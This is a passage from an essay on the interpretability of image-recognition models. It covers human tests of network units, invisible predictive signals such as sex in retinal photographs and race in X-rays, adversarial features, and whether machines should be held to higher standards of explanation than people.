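The 80% figure overstates how easy the units are to understand. The two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more than all but about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Even so, scores fell sharply with real examples and came close to guessing with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images but understood little about its response to the rest. Units that were easy to understand in the first test weren't necessarily easy in the harder one.

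Single-unit tests also assume, as the researchers acknowledge, that the network stores each feature in its own unit. If blueness and size are mixed across two units, as in the rotated coordinates described earlier, people will find both units confusing even though the network represents both features perfectly well. Low scores therefore show that individual units are a poor place to look for understandable features, not that the network has none.

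The tests also don't measure how a unit affects the model's answer. A unit may respond clearly to curved beaks but have no influence on the predicted species. And knowing what each of two units responds to doesn't show how later layers combine their outputs.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that a network has spread over many units. Their designers often treat sparsity as a sign that a feature is readable. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this for ordinary units and found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit was active and how well people understood it. Autoencoder features may behave differently, which is a reason to test them on people rather than rely on sparsity alone.

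Some researchers have done this in part. For CFM, Wittenmayer and colleagues had people rate about 1,000 sparse concepts for consistency, with the mixed results described earlier. *Show and Tell* (2025) similarly asked people to what extent a set of images for a unit in a concept bottleneck shared a common concept. These ratings show whether people can see a theme in a set of images, but not whether they can predict which other images will activate the feature. The experiments on single units suggest that predicting this is much harder.

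Cost is one reason to use other tests. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing an autoencoder with 8,192 features would cost about $29,000, and one with 49,152 about $175,000. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes cheaper automated methods, in which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and then tests it. But a language model can check thousands more images than a person can, so a feature that passes such a test may still be too complicated for people to understand. Running the two-photograph task on a few hundred features would cost about a thousand dollars. Including the less extreme photographs would show whether people understand the features or only recognise their best examples.

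## What if the useful evidence is something people cannot see?

The people who overlooked buckets and awnings in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment could have found them by looking longer, but that doesn't always work. For example, neural networks can tell men from women in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, although eye doctors can't.

A model restricted to named concepts cannot use evidence that people cannot see. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are women, and every feature doctors can name, and every combination of those features, is equally common in both sexes. A concept bottleneck model could then score each feature perfectly and still be right about the patient's sex only 50% of the time, while an unrestricted network might be right 86% of the time. The loss in accuracy is smaller if the named features carry some of the same information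 as the unseen evidence. Leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name, can hide the loss.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Poplin and colleagues first showed that networks could predict age and sex from photographs of the retina in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017). They trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

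Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had replicated this result. Others have since come close. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues built a model with software that requires no programming, using 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers. The model had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time, falling to 77.0% on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93 from one photograph and 0.95 when averaging both eyes. But Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (2021), reached an AUC of only 0.80 on a more varied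 population of patients, even with 135,667 photographs.

Models that use named features predict sex from retinal photographs considerably less well than the best networks. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier model that used measurements such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. It had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Korot and colleagues take the difference as a sign of how limited human-chosen features are. However, that model was trained on only 111 photographs, compared with almost 1.8 million for Poplin and colleagues' network. When Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on about 3,300 photographs, its AUC was at most 0.73, lower than the measurement-based model's. The patients also differed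 between studies, so nobody knows how large the gap would be on matched data.

### Race from a chest X-ray

Most radiologists assumed that medical images didn't reveal a patient's race, and *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance at guessing it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict race from three collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients. The labels were the patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which the researchers treat as a social category rather than a biological one. AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other collections.

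The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The researchers also tested bone density, which may be higher on average in Black patients, by removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

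They also filtered the images to separate broad, gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) from fine edges and textures (high frequencies). A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing the fine detail, while a high-pass filter keeps only that detail. The filter's diameter sets the cutoff between the two. With low-pass filters, the networks did well even on very blurry images, and performance dropped markedly only at a diameter of about ten. With high-pass filters, they still did well at a diameter of 100, although the images no longer contained any recognisable anatomy and the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were X-rays.

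The information is therefore spread across more than one range of frequencies and more than one part of the image. In most cases, a ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. A network trained on a set with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, which suggests that disease plays a larger part than the other tests imply. But balancing a dataset often means discarding images, which could explain some of the drop.

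Gichoya and colleagues warn that diagnostic models may use race to produce different results for different groups. Their experiments show that such a model could pick up race without anyone noticing, and that a designer couldn't easily remove the information about race from the images. They don't test whether diagnostic models use it, because a network trained to predict race doesn't show what a network trained to find pneumonia relies on.

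A concept bottleneck might keep information about race out of the model. If diagnoses alone predict race with an AUC of at most 0.61, a model given only correct yes-or-no findings of this kind would learn little about race. But the model's concept scores could leak information about race, so someone would have to check whether they predict it.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

The retina and the X-ray may contain anatomical signs that people simply haven't found yet. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied patterns that seem to mean nothing to people at all. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

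average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is also robust if it remains useful after someone makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

An invented example shows how a feature can be useful, invisible and easy to destroy. An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. The images could contain a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each value. In cat pictures, values marked plus would be on average one level higher than usual and values marked minus one level lower, while in dog pictures the reverse would be true. If the values also varied randomly by about 20 levels, nobody could see the pattern. But a computer could add up all the deviations, reversing the sign of those marked minus. The pattern would contribute 3,072 to the total for a cat and −3,072 for a dog, while the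 random variation, if independent from value to value, would contribute only about 20 × √3,072 ≈ 1,100. The total would identify the animal about 99.7% of the time. Shifting every value by two levels against the pattern would reverse the evidence, but the picture would look the same.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
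2. For each training photograph, such as one of a dog, they chose a target class, such as "cat".
3. They adjusted the pixels very slightly until the network classified the dog as a cat. Researchers call the result an adversarial example.
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
5. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with their correct labels.

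They chose each target class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as "cat" for every dog. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed target classes | 43.7 | 64.4 |

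The fixed rule gives the most striking result, because everything a person can see in that training set points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from visible shapes would label ordinary pictures of dogs as cats. The actual network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations.

The experiment shows that adversarial alterations include patterns found in real cat photographs. If the alterations had no connection to what the classes look like, as many researchers had believed, a network trained on them should have learned nothing about ordinary cats. Training that rewards only accuracy does nothing to stop a network from using these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that designers would have to train the network differently to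 make such an explanation possible.

The result shows that invisible patterns are enough for moderate accuracy, but not how much of the original 95.3% accuracy depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may exploit quirks of one particular network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use predictive features.

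### Knowledge or a fragile shortcut?

These signals may be knowledge that people don't have yet, which a model limited to existing concepts would discard. Research on bowel cancer supports this view. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), a network predicted patients' survival from microscope images of their tumours. The researchers sorted the image patches into clusters, and the cluster with the highest risk score showed fat tissue by the tumour. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a review of the evidence, reports that this feature overlaps substantially with direct contact between tumour and fat cells, which pathologists had already observed. Trained pathologists can check for this contact on routine slides. All the studies in the review were retrospective, so its predictive value has yet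 to be confirmed in patients followed from diagnosis. The contact was also visible all along, so a concept model could have used it once somebody had named it.

The opposite view is that signals people can't see are often fragile, or stand in for something nobody wants the model to use. A model without them might be more accurate in new conditions. Suppose a network using an invisible pattern is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and one using only visible signs is right 85% of the time. If the pattern is useless in some new images, the first network can only guess on those. The second network becomes more accurate overall once such images make up more than about 22% of the total.

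When Korot and colleagues tested their model at Moorfields Eye Hospital, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Accuracy there was 85.4% for eyes without damage to the fovea, the centre of the retina, and 69.4% for eyes with such damage. Both groups' photographs came from the same hospital and type of camera, so the drop seems to come mostly from disease rather than the new equipment. The signal therefore also appears outside UK Biobank, but it is unreliable in the patients an eye hospital sees most.

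The race signal, by contrast, worked almost as well at other hospitals. It may be undesirable in a diagnostic model, but testing the model at a new hospital wouldn't necessarily expose it. Visible evidence can fail too, as it did when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind their birds. A plausible explanation doesn't guarantee reliability either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors had good reason to expect these drugs to help after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths.

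#### Training networks to use what people see

Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that tiny changes can reverse. At each step, it finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image with its original label. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes the remaining features as closer to what people recognise, but notes that most defences of this kind lower accuracy on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that robust training can rule out the most accurate classifier. They also construct a case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable.

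Removing the fragile patterns from the training images is harder than it first seemed. Ilyas and colleagues generated images that mostly contained features used by a robust network, and reported that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* examined this approach with changes limited to 8/255 and reported 2.0% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

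A designer could also train a network to use the parts of an image that experts examine, by penalising it for using other parts. This could stop it from relying on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. But it wouldn't remove the race signal, which is present both inside and outside the lungs, or the sex signal, which seems to come from the optic disc and blood vessels that ophthalmologists examine. None of these studies trained a network this way and tested it at a new hospital, so they don't show whether accuracy there would rise or fall.

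### Can people learn to see it?

Delavari and colleagues tried to turn the sex signal in the retina into something doctors could recognise. They used their network to alter retinal photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained a sharper optic disc and thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels. The researchers used these images and saliency maps to form 14 hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

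They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine differences were statistically significant. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five remained significant. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

The second test was essential. In the first, men had an average of 379 vessel branches and women 329, a difference of 1.07 standard deviations. In the second, the averages were 351 and 335, a difference of 0.27. The difference in optic disc size fell from 0.71 standard deviations to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Someone who had stopped at the altered images, or even at the first 100 photographs, would have accepted several false or exaggerated signs.

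The researchers then taught the verified differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Participants saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| Group | Correct before training (%) | Correct after training (%) |
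|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6 | 65.9 |
| Non-experts | 52.0 | 66.2 |

The AUC measures how often a network would pick the man's eye from a pair, so people's scores are directly comparable with those of the networks. People scored close to the researchers' own network, which had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, but far below the best network, which had an AUC of 0.97. In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the research, says that this shortfall means there are more differences to discover.

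A rough calculation supports her. The five verified differences range from 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If they were independent, they would combine to about 0.55, and someone who measured all five perfectly would pick the correct eye about 65% of the time. People therefore did about as well as these signs allow, and more practice with the same signs probably wouldn't have helped much. It isn't certain that they relied on those signs, though, because everyone received both the presentation and the practice with feedback, and some of the improvement may have come from the practice alone.

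In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the same team applied part of this method to eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, and their networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Saliency maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but they haven't yet tested specific differences on new photographs.

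Newer image generators can produce more realistic counterfactual images, which show how a photograph would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes a 2024 system, StylEx, that finds the visual attributes a classifier responds to and displays them for experts to interpret. These attributes are only a source of hypotheses, because the system isn't designed to identify causes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate altered retinal scans for both ordinary and robust classifiers. Doctors already know signs of the diseases in these scans, such as fluid under the retina, so they can judge whether the changes make sense.

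That check isn't available when nobody knows the signs. Also, the smallest change that reverses an ordinary network's answer is often an adversarial one, which people can't see. To produce a useful picture, a method has to favour larger, realistic changes, so it may leave out the evidence that people can't see. Methods that look for anomalies in retinal images without labels have a similar bias. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues found in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that these methods mostly detect established signs with strong contrast and clear outlines, and have trouble with subtler ones.

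Few of these methods have been tested in the way the one with the 26 ophthalmologists was. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier to create images that move from "healthy" to "diseased", so that clinicians can study how a model fails. It leaves to future work whether clinicians find the images useful.

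## Should a machine explain its perception when people cannot explain theirs?

People often judge images well without being able to explain how. After 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study could pick out a man's retina about two-thirds of the time, but nobody established which signs they used. If we accept unexplained judgments from doctors and birdwatchers, it may seem unfair to demand an explanation from a vision model.

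### What people know about their own judgements

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked about it directly. A study of 378 people choosing between four nightgowns also found that position affected the choice.

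In another experiment, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly, but whose appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group said the features had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike had made them find the features irritating.

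Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer the causes of such judgements from general beliefs about what usually matters, rather than observing them. A shopper mentions the fabric because she believes that fabric affects quality and position doesn't. Her explanation will be right whenever that belief fits the case, even though she hasn't observed what caused her judgement. Similarly, a post-hoc explanation of a neural network can be plausible without matching what the network did.

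The studies have limits. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they admit that they predicted the real influences no better than their participants did. The stocking study compares choices across a group, so it can't show which shoppers the position influenced. Critics soon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined what they meant by mental processes, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

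*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many researchers have misread the stocking study, because they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and that one felt smoother, without knowing that its position made it feel smoother. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't make human judgement much more transparent, because someone checking a judgement usually wants to know what influenced it, and the shopper can't tell them.

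### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

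Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% when it includes everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps as they happened.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Some explanations must have been false, because they cited a feature that only the substituted face had. One participant, for instance, had chosen a blonde woman but gave the dark hair of the woman in the substituted photograph as the reason. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices.

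The same group repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). People tasted or smelled two samples and chose one. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents, so people explained their choice while sampling the one they had rejected. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they missed at least half.

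These experiments show that a sincere, detailed explanation can be false and that the person giving it may not be able to tell, but they don't show that most explanations are false. Choosing a face or a jam has low stakes and no right answer, and the experiments relied on swaps that don't happen in ordinary life. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph wasn't smiling, so they had evidently remembered something about their real choice.

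### Recognising an object and justifying a decision

Shoppers and participants in the face experiments easily gave reasons. But Nisbett and Wilson note that people are usually stumped when asked how they perceived or remembered something, and they treat it as already established that people have almost no awareness of these processes. They write that it would be absurd to ask someone how much they relied on converging lines when judging depth.

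Radiologists can tell abnormal images from normal ones better than chance after a glimpse too short for them to locate a lesion. At that point they have a judgement but can't point to anything that supports it. With more time, a radiologist can find the lesion and describe its shape and edges to a colleague, who can look for herself. The lesion justifies the judgement, even if the radiologist first reached it from the glimpse.

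A request to explain an identification can therefore mean several things, and people and models differ in how well they can meet it. The table uses the indigo bunting as an example.

| Question | Birdwatcher | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| How did light or pixels become "blue crown"? | Can't say | Engineers can record every calculation, but people can rarely follow it |
| Did the blue crown influence the answer? | Can only infer it, and may be wrong | Researchers can alter the crown and run the model again |
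| Is a blue crown good evidence of a bunting? | Can argue for it, and others can check | People can check it if the model's concepts have names |

The experiments on stockings and faces mainly test whether people know what influenced their judgements. People can still give good evidence for a judgement without knowing this. When the birdwatcher says "It has a blue crown and no brown wing bars", she supports her identification even if she actually recognised the bird by its posture, because anyone can compare the photograph with a field guide. But her statement may be a poor guide to how she will identify the next bird, especially if its crown is hidden.

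### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms hold them to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People justify decisions by giving a few reasons, and nobody requires them to describe the brain processes involved.
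2. These reasons don't reveal the processes and are sometimes wrong about them, so human decisions are largely opaque too.
3. An algorithm that supports or replaces such a decision serves the same practical purpose, so its justification should take the same form.
4. Algorithms can provide explanations of this form.

Some scholars conclude that we shouldn't require algorithms to reveal their inner workings when we accept ordinary reasons from people. The standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

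The argument that human decisions are opaque draws on research into unconscious prejudice and on how courts work. One review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may also search earlier cases for support, so the published reasons may not be the real ones.

Later experiments support their view of why people apply different standards. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Their explanation, as Young (2022) summarises it, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. However, these results can't settle what we should require, because a standard that people hold for a bad reason may still have a good justification.

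The claim that justifications should take the same form relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance describes matter, the design stance describes how parts work together, and the intentional stance describes beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, the intentional explanation is enough, and a list of her brain states would be useless to almost everyone. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give something comparable, such as the main factors in a decision and their weights, or the change that would have reversed it. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done 10% or less of his driving at night.

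They support a right to an explanation, and they accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They mainly worry that regulators will exclude more accurate systems by insisting on readable inner workings. How serious this worry is depends on how much readability reduces accuracy. The best concept bottleneck in Tapli and colleagues' tests was 0.4 points less accurate than a linear probe, and requiring a model with a gap that small would sacrifice little. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik reported a 15-point gap on CUB, which would be a much stronger reason to object.

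For images, the weakest part of the argument is its claim that algorithms can give ordinary reasons. A driver knows what night driving is, but an image classifier starts from pixels. It may be true that the classifier's answer would change if one pixel were bluer, but this gives nobody a reason to accept or reject the answer. Someone has to find meaningful features in the model, or build them in, before it can offer explanations like the insurer's.

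Treating human reasons as good enough is also a problem. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies. They use it to show that group discussion doesn't guarantee good justifications. The experiment also shows that people may accept an explanation that tells them nothing, which a machine could exploit as easily as a person could.

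### When reasons aren't enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that it is sometimes justified to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. The intentional stance explains behaviour through beliefs and decisions, so it would say that the system "believed" the aircraft was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. This explanation is understandable but omits the most useful fact, that the system depended heavily on a single sensor. Engineers need an explanation of the system's design to prevent similar crashes.

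Design can matter when we explain people's behaviour too. Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss patients with a neurological disorder that makes them swear involuntarily. We wouldn't explain their swearing by an intention to insult anyone. But we understand the design of most algorithms better than that of the brain, and can change it more easily, so we are more responsible for what algorithms do. Everyone in the debate agrees that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Since more transparency is feasible for algorithms, the default standard for them should be higher.

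This is a good argument for giving investigators access to a system, but it doesn't show that every prediction needs a readable explanation. Zerilli and colleagues could reply that a passenger and an accident investigator need different things. The Boeing system was also conventional control software, and engineers had written its rules. Engineers know the architecture of a deep network equally well, but not what its trained weights mean.

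Some facts about a network's design are still informative. A BagNet's design, for example, guarantees that each feature depends on one small image patch, whatever the weights are. Nobody could give a comparable guarantee about a birdwatcher. The default would favour such a guarantee if it lowered accuracy only slightly, but small patches lower accuracy considerably, so the loss may not be reasonable.

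Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is that some networks have no ordinary reasons to give. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, each representing the colour of a pixel. One of the features that decides whether it detects a dog is

x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³.

No everyday belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this number. According to Dennett, we can attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps predict its behavior. If no such attribution predicts the classifier's answers, an explanation in terms of beliefs is just a story about it. An approximate explanation doesn't solve the problem, because we can't check it against a feature we don't understand.

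The formula is invented, but the real units that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested had a similar problem, since people mostly learned to recognise only the images that produced the most extreme responses. The label "dog detector" might predict such a unit's response to a few images and fail on most others, which would make it a poor explanation by Dennett's test.

However, the argument doesn't show that a network is permanently unreadable. A rotation or a sparse autoencoder may separate features that the network has mixed, and designers can build in named concepts from the start. If these methods fail, it isn't clear how a design explanation would help the person who receives the network's decision. For example, a patient who can't interpret the formula gains nothing from learning that the network computes it in its ninth layer.

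### Reasons that change what people do next

Another reply is that people are often wrong about why they decided something, but giving a reason can affect what they do later. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when she had really disliked his clothes. If she then hires someone with no experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she may start to pay attention to experience. Her explanation was false when she gave it, but it becomes a better guide to her later decisions. Some philosophers call this mindshaping, because describing one's own mind helps to shape it.

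In follow-up studies of choice blindness, participants who saw the same pairs of faces again tended to choose the face they had given reasons for, rather than the one they had originally preferred. In a similar experiment on political opinions, researchers misled people about which view they had expressed. Some people's opinions then shifted towards the false answer, and the shift could last a week, especially if they had given reasons for that answer.

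A post-hoc explanation of a neural network usually does not make the network act on the reasons given. For example, one program might predict whether prisoners will reoffend while a separate program explains the predictions. If the first relies on ethnicity but the second cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the data, nothing pushes the first program to start using age, so the explanation will stay wrong until someone notices. People may still assume, as they would with a doctor, that the machine will act on the reasons given.

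This reply identifies a real difference, but it shows only that human explanations can sometimes become more reliable, not that they already predict people's decisions better than machine explanations predict a model's. The same mechanism can also preserve a mistake, as when the people in the political experiment became more consistent by adopting opinions they hadn't held.

Stating a reason is more likely to change how people make decisions than how they perceive. A recruiter can resolve to give experience more weight. A birdwatcher who says she recognised a bunting by its blue crown may check the crown next time, but saying so won't change how her visual system recognises birds at a glance. In professional training, many experts first learn to look for signs deliberately and later recognise them automatically, so their intuitions partly rest on reasons that they or their teachers once stated.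 But people can also learn from feedback alone, without knowing what they have learned, which is closer to how a neural network learns.

In a concept bottleneck model without leakage or a side channel, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction, so the model has to use any correction a person makes to it. The correction affects only the current photograph, though, and the model will make the same mistake on the next one unless someone retrains it.

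### Why seeing differently matters

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if machines are as transparent as people, they may still need to be more transparent, because the need depends on what the hidden processes might do. Human processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so we have a good idea of their effects, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and the goals of their designers. Hill's examples of possible effects range from AI systems that threaten humanity to algorithms that find new and better-hidden ways to discriminate.

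People share a visual system and know many of its usual errors. They expect each other to miss a brown bird among dead leaves or to misjudge a colour at dusk. If a colleague says that a bird has a blue crown, we have a fair idea of how they could be wrong, because we have made similar mistakes ourselves.

Vision models can fail in ways that experience with other people doesn't prepare us for, such as recognising a tench by the angler's fingers or judging a bird's tail from another part of the photograph. If a birdwatcher and a model both report a brown tail, we may need to check their reports in quite different ways.

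However, testing can often reveal unfamiliar failures, so they don't necessarily call for an explanation of each answer. Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference between people and opaque AI if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and we had observed it for a long time. A hospital that has used one unchanged scanner model for ten years might know its errors quite well, but an update could suddenly make some of that knowledge obsolete.

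#### The same mistake many times

Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose two radiologists each miss 5% of tumours, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 tumours, both will miss the same 25. If two hospitals instead use copies of a model that misses 5%, getting a second opinion from the other hospital's copy doesn't help, because both copies miss the same 500. Real radiologists fall between these two cases, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see.

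Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They answer that a supreme court can too, and that a wider impact means higher stakes, which should raise the standard for people and machines alike. This is a fair answer about scale, but it doesn't address the problem of a model repeating the same error. A court publishes its ruling, so lawyers and other judges can criticise it before applying it again. A misread image may leave no sign that anything went wrong, and rerunning the same model won't reveal the error.

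Repetition also has an advantage, because once someone finds the error, engineers can try to correct it in every copy, whereas each radiologist has to learn separately. This is a reason to test a widely used model more thoroughly and to keep looking for errors after its release, but not in itself a reason to attach an explanation to every image.

#### Experiments nobody can run on a person

In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, because they couldn't erase one shopper's memory and show her the stockings in a different order. With a vision model, researchers can run the same frozen network on two versions of a photograph that differ only in the bird's crown, and repeat this for thousands of photographs. They can also measure or replace the activations at any layer.

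Test results can contradict the reasons a model displays. For instance, in Saralajew and colleagues' blurring test, the concept embedding model sometimes predicted a different species even though its concept scores barely changed. Researchers could discover this without trusting the model's own account. With people, even a well-run experiment usually reveals only how a group tends to behave.

Such tests don't explain everything. A blurred image is unusual, and the model may be reacting to the blur itself. If either the crown or the bill is enough to identify a bunting, covering one of them may change nothing even though the model uses both. But the tests show what influenced a decision much better than asking a person does, and they are often easy to run. This weakens the case for treating people and machines alike. Zerilli and colleagues may be right that we overestimate how transparent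 people are, but it doesn't follow that a model should reveal no more than a person can.

### A lower, equal or different standard?

The evidence on human introspection doesn't support a lower standard for machines. People sincerely give false reasons, and there is no benefit in reproducing that weakness. A language model could write a fluent justification for any label a classifier produced, just as people described what they liked about a face they had rejected. The justification might cite real evidence that a reader could check, but it wouldn't show what the classifier had used.

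We can reasonably hold models and people to the same standard for some steps. Nobody can explain how they see that a bird's crown is blue, so a rule requiring a readable account of every step from pixels to "blue crown" would disqualify radiologists and birdwatchers too. We mostly judge people on this step by how often they are right, and we can judge a model the same way. The step from visible findings to a diagnosis is different, because a radiologist can normally name the findings and a colleague can dispute them. Asking a model to name its findings is therefore not a double standard. A concept bottleneck separates visible findings from the final decision in the same way, provided its scores measure what their names suggest.

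The differences between human and machine vision justify giving investigators access to the model, testing it in the conditions in which it will be used, and checking that the evidence it displays really affects its answers. None of these further requirements depends on a person understanding the whole network. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue more generally that opening an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny isn't the best way to achieve the goals usually given for it, such as fair procedures and the ability to contest a decision.

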